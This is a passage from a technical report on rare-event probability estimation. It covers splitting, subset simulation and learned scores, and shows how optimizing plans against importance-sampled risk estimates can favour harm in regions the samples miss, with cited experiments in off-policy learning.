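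At the start of the upper channel, the horizontal score gives the same value to particles that have made different amounts of progress. Rolland and Simonnet, who studied almost the same landscape, put the first upper barrier at about (−0.6, 1.1), 2.32 energy units above the left well. A particle at the top of this barrier has finished the hardest part of its route. According to the formula for the landscape, a particle on the lower side can reach the same horizontal position with only about 1.1 units, but it still has most of the climb to the lower pass ahead of it.

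The probability of reaching a height ΔV falls roughly like e^(−βΔV). At β = 10, only about e^(−12), or one in 160,000, of the runs that reach −0.6 should therefore get there over the upper barrier. With an ensemble of 100 runs, about 0.06% of studies would include such a run. This is close to the observed 0.04%, although the calculation ignores everything except the energies. The distance score does much better because it also rises when the particle moves upwards, so the two barriers have similar scores.

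### Apparent bias

An analyst who used the horizontal score would probably not notice the problem. About one study in 2,700 gives a non-zero estimate from the upper channel alone, so there is a 96% chance that a set of 100 contains no such study. The average would then be about a quarter of the true value, and the confidence interval would reflect only the scatter among lower-channel studies.

Bréhier and colleagues found that with too few studies, the confidence intervals for different scores did not overlap. This could make the algorithm look biased, so they call the effect "apparent bias", a term from earlier work on splitting. The intervals were too narrow because the sample variance was far below the true variance. With more studies, the intervals eventually overlapped, except in a harder case at β = 13, where 6 million were not enough.

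This does not conflict with the proof of unbiasedness, because the average depends heavily on the long upper tail of the distribution of estimates. In one set of 6 million studies with the horizontal score, the mean was 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but leaving out the 100 largest estimates reduced it to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Someone who can run only a limited number of studies will almost always get no estimates that large.

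A second experiment by Bréhier and colleagues indicates that the two channels, rather than the rarity of the event, were probably the cause. They used a landscape with an adjustable parameter that creates either one path between the wells or two mirror-image paths. With one path, four different scores gave similar scatter, even for very rare events. With two paths and about the same overall probability, the horizontal score, which was the only one that treated the two paths differently, fluctuated far more than the other three.

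The share of studies that return zero is a poor guide to the quality of a score. In the first experiment, the distance score was better than the horizontal score, yet it returned zero in 38% of studies and the horizontal score in only 8%. Runs in the upper channel tend to get stuck in the shallow well, where the distance score is already close to its maximum, and the copies often get no further. The horizontal score avoids most of these extinctions because its runs hardly ever enter the upper channel.

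A factor of four is a modest error in rare-event estimation. It would matter for a plan whose true risk was just above the limit δ, but it is much smaller than the factor of a hundred in the car example. The size of the error depends on how much the neglected path contributes to the probability of failure, and the two channels here contribute fairly similar amounts.

The choice of score also matters less in some problems. Lopes and Lelièvre applied splitting to a change of shape in a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, and checked the results against direct simulation. They describe the results as reliable for a large class of sensible scores.

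### The most likely path

Rolland and Simonnet showed that the error grows as the event becomes rarer. In their version of the landscape, most crossings use the lower channel when β is below about 5, because it is shorter. Above 5, energy matters more than length, and most crossings use the upper channel, whose highest barrier is 2.32, compared with 2.6 for the lower channel. With a horizontal score, the algorithm produced crossings through both channels near β = 5, but at β = 10 it typically produced crossings only through the lower one, even with 20,000 runs per study.

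They measured the average number of rounds divided by N, which should approach ln(1/μ). This quantity describes a typical study better than the mean estimate does, because a few huge estimates have little effect on it. At low noise, the true probability shrinks roughly like e^(−2.32β), but the estimates from the horizontal score shrank approximately like e^(−2.6β), the rate for the lower pass, and were eventually too low by more than a factor of ten. A score based on the committor did not have this problem.

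Rolland and Simonnet also looked at the average duration of a crossing, which should grow quickly with β because particles in the upper channel spend a long time in the shallow well. With the horizontal score, the duration grew at first, then fell back towards the value for the lower channel. With more runs (a larger N), the fall began at a higher β, but their simplified model suggests that N has to grow exponentially with β to keep the same accuracy. For any fixed N, the algorithm misses the main path once crossings are rare enough.

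Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) had already derived general conditions of this kind in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting*. They showed that the thresholds must be consistent with the most likely path to the rare event for the method to be asymptotically efficient, but that this is often not enough. So a designer may correctly identify the most likely path and still have an inefficient score. The dominating point is likewise a necessary but insufficient guide in importance sampling.

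### Subset simulation

Structural engineers use a method related to splitting called subset simulation. It suits problems in which the circumstances are a fixed list of numbers, such as loads and material strengths, rather than a process that unfolds over time. A performance function g gives the safety margin, and harm occurs when g is below zero, so the score is −g.

The method draws N samples from p and keeps a fixed fraction p₀, often a tenth, with the smallest margins. It generates new samples by short random walks from these, rejecting any step that would raise the margin above the threshold, and then repeats the selection. If the final sample contains N_f failures after j selections, the estimate is p₀ʲ · N_f/N. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021) uses this estimate to search for better structural designs, so the method already helps people choose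 among plans.

The method treats the system as a black box, which its supporters consider an advantage. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) emphasizes that it needs no specific information about the system beyond an input–output model. Breitung replied with a series of counterexamples in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017). In most of them, the behaviour of the margin near the centre of the distribution gives a false idea of where the failures are.

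One of them has two independent standard normal variables, u₁ and u₂, and harm occurs if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5. The first failure is about 110 times as likely as the second. As u₁ rises, its margin falls slowly from 0.85 to 0.5 and then drops steeply to zero just before the failure. The margin for u₂ starts higher, at 2.3, but falls quickly to 0.3 and then levels off. The overall margin g is the smaller of the two. The table shows how much probability lies on each side as the threshold falls.

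| Margin below | Probability on the u₁ side | Probability on the u₂ side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0062 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 (harm) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At a threshold of 0.3, more than 99% of the remaining probability is on the u₂ side, although 99% of the harm is on the u₁ side. Breitung used 500 samples per level, so only two or three would be on the u₁ side at that point, and selection can easily eliminate them. Breitung's samples did move in the wrong direction. A study that loses the u₁ side completely will return an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 110 times too low.

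Breitung also reported that subset simulation can give different answers for the same failure region. In one example, harm occurs if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ is below −4. With two linear margins, subset simulation gave the correct value of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. When Breitung replaced the second margin with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same place, the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

The printed formula does not seem to explain this result. The curve never exceeds 0.5, so near the centre it is much smaller than the other margin and should guide the samples towards the more likely failure. If the curve were ten times as high, the first selections would favour large values of u₁, as Breitung describes. The general point still holds, because a margin that is flat near the centre and steep only near the failure cannot guide the early selections towards that failure.

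Another example has four equally likely failure regions, arranged symmetrically. In 50 studies, subset simulation found all four regions only 9 times. It found three in 29 studies, two in 11 and one in the remaining study. Because the regions are mirror images, the same fraction of samples passes each threshold in every region. The product of these fractions is therefore about right whichever regions remain, contrary to Breitung's conclusion that the probability would be too low. The losses still show how easily a region can disappear by chance, even when all four are scored alike. If the regions had different shapes, the estimate could be wrong too.

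Breitung advised using subset simulation only where another method can confirm the result. The proof by Bréhier and colleagues is limited reassurance here, because they had in mind processes that unfold in time, which the algorithm can restart from any point.

### Learned scores

Because the committor is the ideal score, many researchers now try to approximate it from simulations, often with a neural network. Training the network requires examples of runs between safety and failure, which plain simulation rarely produces. *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths* (2025) addresses this shortage by training a generative model to supply more points from the region in between. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) lists other approaches, including one that gathers training data using higher temperatures.

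Esclapez and colleagues tested a learned score on a simplified model, with about 10,000 variables, of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards. The rare event is the start of a collapse. They collected the runs that collapsed in earlier studies, compressed them to a few dimensions and fitted an average path through them. A state's score depends on how far along this path it is and how close it is to the path. They began with strong noise, which makes collapses common, and refitted the path as they reduced the noise step by step.

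The learned score performed better than two hand-designed scores. The simpler of the two, the strength of the circulation, led to extinction in all 100 studies once the noise was low enough. At an intermediate level of noise, the average estimate with this score stayed near zero over about the first 60 studies, until a couple of high values raised it. The two-channel problem showed the same pattern of apparent bias in a much smaller model.

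They also varied how quickly the score falls with distance from the learned path. At the lowest noise level, their standard setting gave a collapse probability of 6.81 × 10⁻⁹. When the score fell ten times as fast, the estimate dropped to 6.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a tenth of that. They attribute the drop to the narrow tube around the known path, which keeps the simulation from exploring other routes. The standard error computed from the narrow score's 100 studies is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, far too small to account for the difference. However, 43 of those studies ended in extinction, compared with none under the standard setting, which was a warning sign.

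The ocean model appeared to have only one path to collapse, so Esclapez and colleagues tested whether the procedure could handle two by applying it to the landscape with the upper and lower channels. It identified both and built a score that resembled the true committor. But they had set β to 4.67, near the value where the two channels are equally common, so that the initial studies would contain crossings of both kinds. They describe the learned score as robust provided that both channels appear in the data.

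That condition is hard to meet when it matters most. At β = 10, the initial studies would use a horizontal score, and Bréhier and colleagues' results suggest that practically all the crossings in those studies would be in the lower channel. A score fitted to those crossings would favour the lower channel even more. Starting with strong noise does not fully solve this either, because the main path can change as the noise falls, as it does in Rolland and Simonnet's version of this landscape. In the ocean model, though, the average path moved only moderately.

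A learned score can sometimes help find a path missing from its initial data. In *Optimal Rejection-Free Path Sampling*, Lazzeri, Bolhuis and Covino (2025) trained a neural network to approximate the committor while it guided a different sampling method, which grows new runs forwards and backwards from points on earlier runs. They tested it on a landscape with two channels and started all ten trials in the easier channel. The method quickly found the other channel and sampled both in the right proportions. It chooses some of its starting points from short, unsuccessful runs near the safe state, where the channels are close together and switching between them is easy.

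The barriers in that test were about 11 and 12 times the thermal energy, so neither channel was much harder to enter than the other. The remaining errors also tended to be in the safer direction, because the network's poor learning near the two end states made the method overestimate the transition rates.

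## How choosing plans by estimated risk favours harm in missed regions

An estimator can miss a failure region even when it assesses only one plan. Choosing among many plans makes the problem worse, because the acceptance rule counts only the harm that appears in the samples.

### Seen harm and missed harm

Suppose that a study makes n draws from a proposal q. Divide the possible circumstances into a set S, which the draws cover, and a set M, which is so improbable under q that a study almost certainly contains no draw from it. The true probability of harm then has two parts:

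μ(π) = s(π) + m(π).

The seen harm, s(π), is the probability under p that x lies in S and the plan causes harm. The missed harm, m(π), is the same probability for M. Unless a draw lands in M, the estimate μ̂(π) depends only on the seen harm.

M can be large. With 10,000 draws from q = N(4,1), only about 0.3% of studies contain a draw below −1, so M can include every value below −1. Under p = N(0,1), 16% of all circumstances are in that range. A plan that causes harm in all of them, and nowhere else, gets an estimate of exactly zero in about 99.7% of studies.

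Now suppose that an optimizer, which can be a person or a program, looks for the plan with the greatest usefulness U(π) that satisfies the acceptance rule. Ignoring sampling noise, it solves this problem:

maximize U(π) subject to s(π) ≤ δ.

The usual way to analyse such a problem is to attach a price λ to the constraint and maximize

U(π) − λ · (s(π) − δ).

The multiplier λ is the usefulness that the optimizer would gain per unit increase in δ. If the constraint applied to true harm, the optimizer would maximize U(π) − λ · (s(π) + m(π) − δ), which gives seen harm s(π) and missed harm m(π) the same weight. Under the estimated constraint, missed harm has no weight, so a change that lowers seen harm by 10⁻⁶ and raises missed harm by 10⁻³ counts as an improvement.

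For example, suppose a plan causes harm if x rises above a or falls below −b, and widening either safety margin reduces usefulness by the same amount per unit. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on true harm, the best plan sets both a and b to 4.42. With the same limit on seen harm, the optimizer can use the whole allowance on the upper side, so it lowers a to 4.27 and reduces b as far as it can. With 10,000 draws from N(4,1), the estimate would hardly ever rule out even b = 1, where the plan causes harm about 16% of the time. Ordinary tests would probably expose a plan that bad, so missed harm is more dangerous when its probability is far above δ but still too low for the harm to show up in everyday trials.

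This can happen without any intent to deceive, and without the optimizer knowing what q is or that M exists. The optimizer could be an engineer who keeps every change that improves performance and passes the safety check. But harm moves into M only where this increases usefulness. If protection against low values of x doesn't reduce usefulness, the optimizer has no reason to remove it.

### A more dangerous plan that passes

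Suppose designers are considering plan A, which causes harm if x ≥ 4. They use the proposal N(4,1), which suits this plan well, with 10,000 draws and a limit of δ = 10⁻⁵. The estimate is accurate, and the rule rejects plan A. The optimizer then returns plan B, which causes harm if x > 5 or x ≤ −3.5. The designers assess it with the same proposal.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen harm | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
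| Missed harm | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| True probability of harm | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Typical estimate | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Relative standard error computed from the sample | 2% | 3% |
| Decision | Reject | Accept |

Plan B is about seven times as dangerous as plan A, but its estimated risk is about 800 times too low and well within the limit. A draw from N(4,1) must fall 7.5 standard deviations below the mean to reach the lower failure region. The chance that any of the 10,000 draws does so is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

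Plain simulation with the same number of runs would probably have rejected plan B. About 90% of such studies contain at least one harmful run, and a single harmful run puts the estimate at 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit. Plain simulation would be much worse for plan A, which it would accept in the 73% of studies that contain no harmful run.

As in the sensor example, extremely rare overestimates keep the estimator unbiased. They occur in about one study in 3 billion, and the acceptance rule rejects plan B in those studies. In the studies where the rule accepts plan B, the average estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low because the overestimates are excluded.

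### The optimizer's curse

Selection can also mislead in a more familiar way, known as the optimizer's curse or winner's curse. Picking the best of many noisy estimates usually means picking an option that chance made look better than it is. If three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard error of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, revised some of the figures in their 2006 paper but still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

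*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from a simple inequality. For estimates of harm, with π̂ as the plan that has the lowest estimate, it becomes

average of μ̂(π̂) ≤ smallest μ(π) ≤ average of μ(π̂).

The first step holds because the lowest estimate in a study is never above any plan's estimate, and each plan's estimate is right on average. The second step holds because no plan has less true harm than the safest one.

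Suppose 100 plans all have a true probability of harm of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, slightly over the limit, and 480 well-aimed runs per plan give each estimate a relative error of 10%. The lowest estimate will be around 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the rule will accept a plan it should reject. Running the chosen plan another 480 times with fresh draws from the same proposal would correct the mistake about 95% of the time, because the new draws are independent of the ones that led to its selection.

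Fresh draws do not correct the estimate for plan B, because they miss the same region as the original draws. The designers would need about 2 × 10¹³ draws from N(4,1) for an even chance of seeing one failure below −3.5.

Statistical corrections for the winner's curse fail for a similar reason. Many of them shrink each estimate towards a typical value, with noisier estimates shrunk more. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a version that sets the shrinkage separately for each experiment. But plan B's estimate appears to have very little noise, so if the estimates for different plans typically vary by a factor of ten, a standard correction on the logarithmic scale would move it only about 0.02% of the way towards the average.

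Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied a closer parallel, policies learned from historical data, in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Analysts often train one model to choose a policy and a second model, on separate data, to predict the policy's benefit. This separation should remove the winner's curse if the predictions are unbiased. Bastani and colleagues proved that the two models can share a systematic error, and that the predicted benefit can then exceed the real one by any amount.

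In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, no assignment could do better than a random one, but the usual evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60%. Of 55 papers found in the journal *Management Science*, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

One source of the shared error is regularization, which prevents a model from overfitting by pulling its predictions towards zero where data are scarce. Importance sampling has a similar effect in a missed region, which adds nothing to the estimate because no samples were drawn there. In both cases the optimizer can lower the estimated risk by choosing plans whose harm falls where there is little data, and a second sample with the same gaps will confirm the low estimate.

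### Proposals built for one plan

The acceptance rule in the example is a chance constraint, which is a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. The designers tuned the proposal on plan A, which is common practice. In *Optimization under rare chance constraints*, Tong, Subramanyam and Rao (2020) observe that most importance-sampling methods build the proposal for a fixed decision. The proposal may stop working well as the decision changes during a search, so designers may have to build several.

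When they wrote *Chance-constrained problems and rare events*, Barrera, Homem-de-Mello and colleagues (2014) knew of no earlier use of importance sampling with chance constraints. They point out that the best proposal may differ from one decision to another, and that a proposal can lower the variance for some decisions while raising it for others. In the extreme case of plans A and B, the proposal N(4,1) lowers the variance by a factor of about 7,000 for plan A and raises it by a factor of about 26 billion for plan B, compared with plain simulation.

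Barrera and colleagues also conclude that the variance should be low for decisions that violate the limit, because the search may otherwise fail to detect the violation. A proposal must therefore work well both on the plans that the designers consider acceptable and on the dangerous plans that the optimizer might try. The designers may not know what those dangerous plans look like. The proposal developed by Barrera and colleagues is efficient for every relevant decision in a communications network, but it relies on the network's special structure.

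Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities*, studied the more direct problem of choosing a design to minimize the probability of failure. They derived a sampling scheme for a fixed design, then used it within gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the design to reduce the estimated probability. The estimate changes only in jumps, when draws switch between harm and safety, so they replaced the sharp boundary between the two with a smooth one.

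In any method of this kind, the samples determine both the estimate and the gradient, so a missed region contributes to neither. Gradient descent therefore does not tend to reduce harm in missed regions, and will increase it if that helps to reduce the harm in the sample.

The choice of proposal and the choice of plan depend on each other. He, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Efficient Stochastic Root Finding and Quantile Estimation*, call this a circular challenge, since a good proposal requires knowing the solution and finding the solution requires a good proposal. They compared a fixed proposal with one tuned to the true solution. If V(π, q) is the variance for plan π under proposal q, the comparison amounts to

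max over π of [min over q of V(π, q)] ≤ min over q of [max over π of V(π, q)].

The left side is the worst variance when each plan has its own best proposal, and the right side is the worst variance under the best single proposal. The gap can be huge if little is known about the solution in advance, as He and colleagues note.

Suppose that one plan fails above 4 and another fails below −4, and that the proposal must be a normal distribution of width one. A proposal centred separately for each plan needs about 450 runs for a relative error of 10%. A single proposal for both plans has its lowest worst-case variance when centred on zero, which is plain simulation, and then needs more than 3 million runs for the same relative error.

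Evaluators sometimes use the failures of other plans to decide where to test a new one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a method that finds failures in related but less robust AI agents and uses them to guide tests of the final agent. The method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. It works if the final agent fails in broadly the same situations as the weaker ones. Heavy optimization against the resulting estimates could undermine that assumption, because it would remove the familiar failures without penalizing new ones.

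### Re-tuned proposals and fixed scenarios

One alternative to using the same proposal for every plan is to tune a new proposal for each. Another is to draw a set of scenarios once and test every plan on it. The table shows how different versions of these approaches would typically treat plan B.

| How the designers choose the tests | Typical estimate for plan B | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from N(4,1) for every plan | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Accept |
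| Proposal re-tuned to plan B, starting from N(4,1) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Accept |
| Proposal re-tuned to plan B, starting from p | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Reject |
| Fixed set of 10,000 weighted scenarios from N(4,1) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Accept |
| Fixed set of 800,000 scenarios from p | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Reject |

Re-tuning the proposal helps only if it starts from draws that can lead it to the lower region. If the designers fit a new proposal to plan B's failures among the draws from N(4,1), every failure they use is above 5, so the new centre is about 5.19. The apparent error falls from 3% to 2%, but the chance of a draw in the lower region also falls, from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If they start from p and use the cross-entropy method, with the distance to the nearest threshold as the guide, the proposal moves towards the lower region and they reject the plan.

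In *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*, Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025) rebuild the proposal at every step of a search for the decision that minimizes the average loss in the worst cases, rather than the probability of harm. At each step, an approximation of the system that needs less computation predicts which circumstances would be worst under the current decision, and the new proposal samples these more often. This keeps the proposal up to date as the decision changes, but it does not sample a failure more often if the approximation does not predict it.

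In *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling*, Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues (2025) update the decision and the proposal together. They proved that, with enough steps, their method is as precise as one that used the best proposal in its chosen family from the start. This resolves the circular dependence under their assumptions, which include a convex objective with a single minimum. A limit on the probability of harm usually makes the set of acceptable plans non-convex, so the result doesn't directly cover the acceptance rule. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and a practical search may stop before it has sampled any failure in a distant region.

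Tong and colleagues approximate the probability of harm without sampling. They base the approximation on the most likely failure under each decision, and they recalculate that failure as part of the optimization. To make this practical, they replace the search for the most likely failure with mathematical conditions that it must satisfy, and they identify cases in which any failure that meets these conditions is the most likely one.

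Plan B falls outside their assumptions because its failure region has two separate parts. Both 5 and −3.5 satisfy the conditions for a local minimum of distance from the origin, but −3.5 is the most likely failure. The assumptions matter because an optimizer that could choose either point would choose 5, which makes the estimated harm smaller.

Re-tuning therefore changes M from a fixed set of circumstances, when all plans share one proposal, to the set of failures that the tuning procedure does not find for each plan. Because these gaps change with the plan, the optimizer may be less likely to exploit them by accident. But missed harm still does not raise a plan's estimated risk, so a long enough search will favour plans on which the tuning fails.

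Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, proposed a library of critical scenarios for testing many different automated vehicles. They rank scenarios by multiplying how often each occurs on real roads by how likely a surrogate model of a vehicle is to fail in it. They also warn that developers can train a vehicle specifically to do well on a test set fixed in advance.

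A surrogate does not behave exactly like the vehicle under test, so a library built from it can ignore critical scenarios. In a follow-up, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) called these scenarios "underweight". Their solution is to test the vehicle on an initial sample, which can include as many scenarios from outside the library as from inside it, and then correct the surrogate and rebuild the library. In simulations of another car cutting in, this made the evaluation 10 to 100 times faster. They treat underweight scenarios mainly as a loss of efficiency, but a test programme too short to include any of them will underestimate the risk.

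If the scenario set is fixed, the optimizer can also adapt to the individual scenarios and may find a plan that avoids harm in all of them but causes harm in the gaps between them. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, and a fresh set from the same distribution would expose it. But a fresh set from N(4,1) would still miss harm below −3.5.

If the scenarios come from p, mathematical guarantees can take the optimizer's freedom into account. In the version that Barrera and colleagues quote, the designers draw N scenarios and accept only plans that cause no harm in any of them. If safety in each scenario is a convex constraint on the plan, the chosen plan's true harm is below δ with probability at least 1 − β, provided that

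N ≥ (2/δ) · (ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of variables that the optimizer can adjust. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, give the example of a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, which takes 7,992 scenarios even for a single variable.

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the same formula gives about 800,000 scenarios for one variable and 20.6 million for 100. About 300,000 harmless runs would be enough for a plan chosen without seeing the scenarios. Barrera and colleagues point out that the bound is often too cautious, but it shows how the evidence needed for a guarantee can grow with the number of variables the optimizer can adjust. If the scenarios were drawn from q, the bound would limit the frequency of harm under q instead of p.

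### When the effect is weak

Selection does little to increase missed harm if there are few plans to choose from. Suppose every candidate causes harm above 5 and also below −b, where b varies evenly between 3 and 6 across candidates. Plans with a smaller b are more useful. With the proposal N(4,1), all candidates have the same typical estimate, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the optimizer picks the most useful one.

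| Number of candidates | Median true harm of the chosen plan | Chance that it exceeds δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 42% |
| 2 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 67% |
| 10 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.6% |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | Almost 100% |

Even with one candidate, the plan has a considerable chance of exceeding the limit, because the estimator misses the lower region however the designers obtained the plan. With ten candidates, a violation is almost certain. This is an unfavourable case because usefulness depends entirely on b. If usefulness were unrelated to missed harm, the chosen plan would be no more dangerous on average than a random candidate.

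The effect is also weak when the failure region hardly depends on the plan. *A Derivative-Free Trust-Region Algorithm for Reliability-Based Optimization* (2015) addresses a problem in which the same combinations of physical quantities cause failure under every design, and the design changes only how likely each combination is. One can therefore reuse a single set of simulations for many designs by reweighting it for each.

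If those simulations cover the whole failure region, the optimizer cannot create a new failure elsewhere. If they miss part of it, a design can still make that part more likely, but the algorithm compares only designs close to the current one before it runs new simulations. Staying close to the current design offers less protection in software, because a small change to a program can create a new way to fail.

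Harm may also reduce usefulness directly, in which case the objective penalises missed harm even if the constraint does not. For example, a car that crashes does not complete its journey. But if each draw of x represents one journey, plan B loses only about one journey in 4,300 this way. A 1% gain in speed would easily make up for that loss, unless the objective penalises a crash much more than a lost journey.

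## Measured cases of optimization against weighted risk estimates

The closest measurements come from machine learning on logged decisions. Hospitals, websites and advertisers keep records of what they did and what followed, and many would like to use those records to find a better policy without trying every candidate. A policy is a kind of plan, a rule that picks an action in each situation. The log serves as the proposal q. It contains the actions that an old policy took, and importance weights correct for the difference between that policy and a new one. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) analyses how to choose the old policy so that later estimates are more precise.

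### Propensity overfitting

Each entry in the log records a context xᵢ (such as a patient's condition), an action aᵢ and the resulting loss ℓᵢ. If the old policy π₀ took that action with probability π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ), the usual estimate of a new policy's average loss, or risk, is

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ · wᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ).

The weighted risk estimate is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance if the old policy, which produced the log, takes every action with some probability. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, showed how the estimate fails when an algorithm searches for the policy that minimizes it. If losses are 0 or 1 and a policy never takes an action that the log records for the same context, all of its weights are zero, so its estimated risk and sample variance are also zero, whatever its true risk. They call this propensity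 overfitting, where a propensity is the probability with which the old policy took an action.

Their example has k contexts and k actions. In each context, one action has a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of 1. The old policy acts at random. Suppose that k is 1,000 and the log has 100,000 entries. The estimator works well for a policy chosen without looking at the log. If that policy is always wrong, its true risk is 1 and its estimated risk is usually between 0.9 and 1.1. But each context appears only about 100 times, which leaves about 900 actions untried in each. A search can find a policy that picks an untried action in every context. Its estimated risk is zero, although its true risk is about 0.999 if it picks among the untried actions at random.

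A fresh log would expose the problem with this policy, because the old policy tries every action equally often. If the old policy had taken the chosen actions only once in a billion times, a fresh log of the same size would almost certainly not contain them either, just as fresh draws from N(4,1) miss the lower failure region of plan B.

The direction of the error depends on how the analyst codes the losses. If the two losses are −2 and −1, every logged action that a policy repeats lowers its estimate, so the search favours policies that copy the log. With 1,000 actions and no repeated contexts, a policy that copies every entry gets an estimate of −1,000 or lower, although the lowest possible true risk is −2. A probability of harm codes harm as 1 and safety as 0, so the search favours policies that avoid the logged actions.

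Swaminathan and Joachims measured the effect on four datasets in which each item has several yes-or-no labels. The loss is the number of wrong labels. They trained a weak classifier on 5% of the data, had it label every training item four times, and kept only its guesses and the losses. The learning algorithms then used this log to search for a better labelling policy. Because the datasets include the correct labels, the researchers could easily measure each learned policy's true loss on new items.

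The table covers the two largest datasets, TMC with 22 labels and LYRL with four. The POEM algorithm uses the usual estimator, caps large weights, and penalizes the variance computed from the sample. Norm-POEM does the same with the self-normalized estimator.

| | TMC: average weight | TMC: wrong labels | LYRL: average weight | LYRL: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1 | 3.44 | 1 | 1.46 |
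| POEM, positive losses | 0.000 | 17.31 | 0.175 | 2.40 |
| POEM, negative losses | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Norm-POEM, positive losses | 0.941 | 2.08 | 0.945 | 0.80 |
| Norm-POEM, negative losses | 0.938 | 2.07 | 0.945 | 0.80 |

With positive losses, POEM's average weight on TMC was zero to three decimal places. The estimated risk is an average of loss times weight, so it must have been close to zero too. But the policy got 17 of the 22 labels wrong. Random guessing would get 11 wrong, and the old policy got fewer than four.

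The variance penalty did not prevent this, because a policy that avoids the logged actions also has almost no estimated variance. Holding out a quarter of the log to choose the algorithm's settings did not prevent it either. The log was also very sparse, containing at most four of the about 4.2 million possible combinations of 22 labels for each item.

POEM did much better with negative losses, its standard setting in the main comparison. The catastrophic result therefore depends on a way of coding losses that an experienced POEM user would probably avoid, although it is the natural way to code estimates of harm.

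### The self-normalized estimator

For any policy fixed in advance, the average weight has an expected value of 1. An average far from 1 is therefore a warning sign, and the self-normalized estimator corrects for it by dividing by the total weight:

R̂ₛₙ(π) = Σ ℓᵢ · wᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Norm-POEM's risk estimate is a weighted average of logged losses, so it cannot fall below the smallest loss in the log. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the estimate, so the way losses are coded hardly matters for Norm-POEM. If a policy gives zero probability to every logged action, its estimate is 0/0, which is undefined, instead of a perfect score. The estimator is slightly biased, but it converges to the true risk as the log grows.

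In the experiments, self-normalization kept the average weight close to 1 and reduced the true loss on all four datasets, even compared with POEM's better coding. It still needed the variance penalty, without which the learned policy got 3.61 labels wrong on TMC, slightly more than the old policy.

Even with self-normalization, a policy can get a low risk estimate by avoiding most of the logged actions and repeating a few that turned out well. Its estimated risk is then the average loss over those few entries.

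### Avoiding the contexts with bad outcomes

In *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) studied how a policy can remove patients from its own weighted estimate. Some hospital patients arrive much sicker than others and do worse under any treatment. A policy cannot choose its patients, but if it picks treatments other than the ones logged for the sickest patients, their records get a weight of zero and their deaths disappear from the estimate.

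Their worked example uses rewards, so higher is better. In half of the contexts, one action gives 1 and all others give 0. In the other half, half of the actions give −1 and the rest give −5. The best policy averages 0. Suppose the log has fewer entries than there are actions and contains only one positive reward. The policy with the highest self-normalized estimate repeats that one successful action and picks unlogged actions wherever the logged ones did badly. Only the successful entry has any weight, so the estimated value is 1. If there are many contexts and the policy picks its unlogged actions at random, its true value is about −1.5.

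When decisions are made in sequence, two actions per step are enough to cause the problem. In another of their examples, a safe first action leads to +1 or −1 with equal probability. A risky first action, which they compare to surgery, leads to +1 half of the time and otherwise to a long series of decisions that always ends in −5. Twenty further decisions allow about a million sequences, so a log of ordinary size omits most of them. If a policy takes the risky action and then follows a sequence missing from the log, every logged −5 gets a weight of zero and the policy's self-normalized estimate is 1. Its true value with these rewards is −2, although the paper prints −1.5.

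Liu and colleagues then tested learning algorithms on a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy. Each simulated patient receives either a full dose or none every month for 30 months, and the reward depends on tumour size and drug use. The old policy mostly follows a standard nine-month schedule. The researchers trained each algorithm on 1,000 logged patients, estimated the value of its policy from another 1,000, and ran the policy in the simulator to find its true value.

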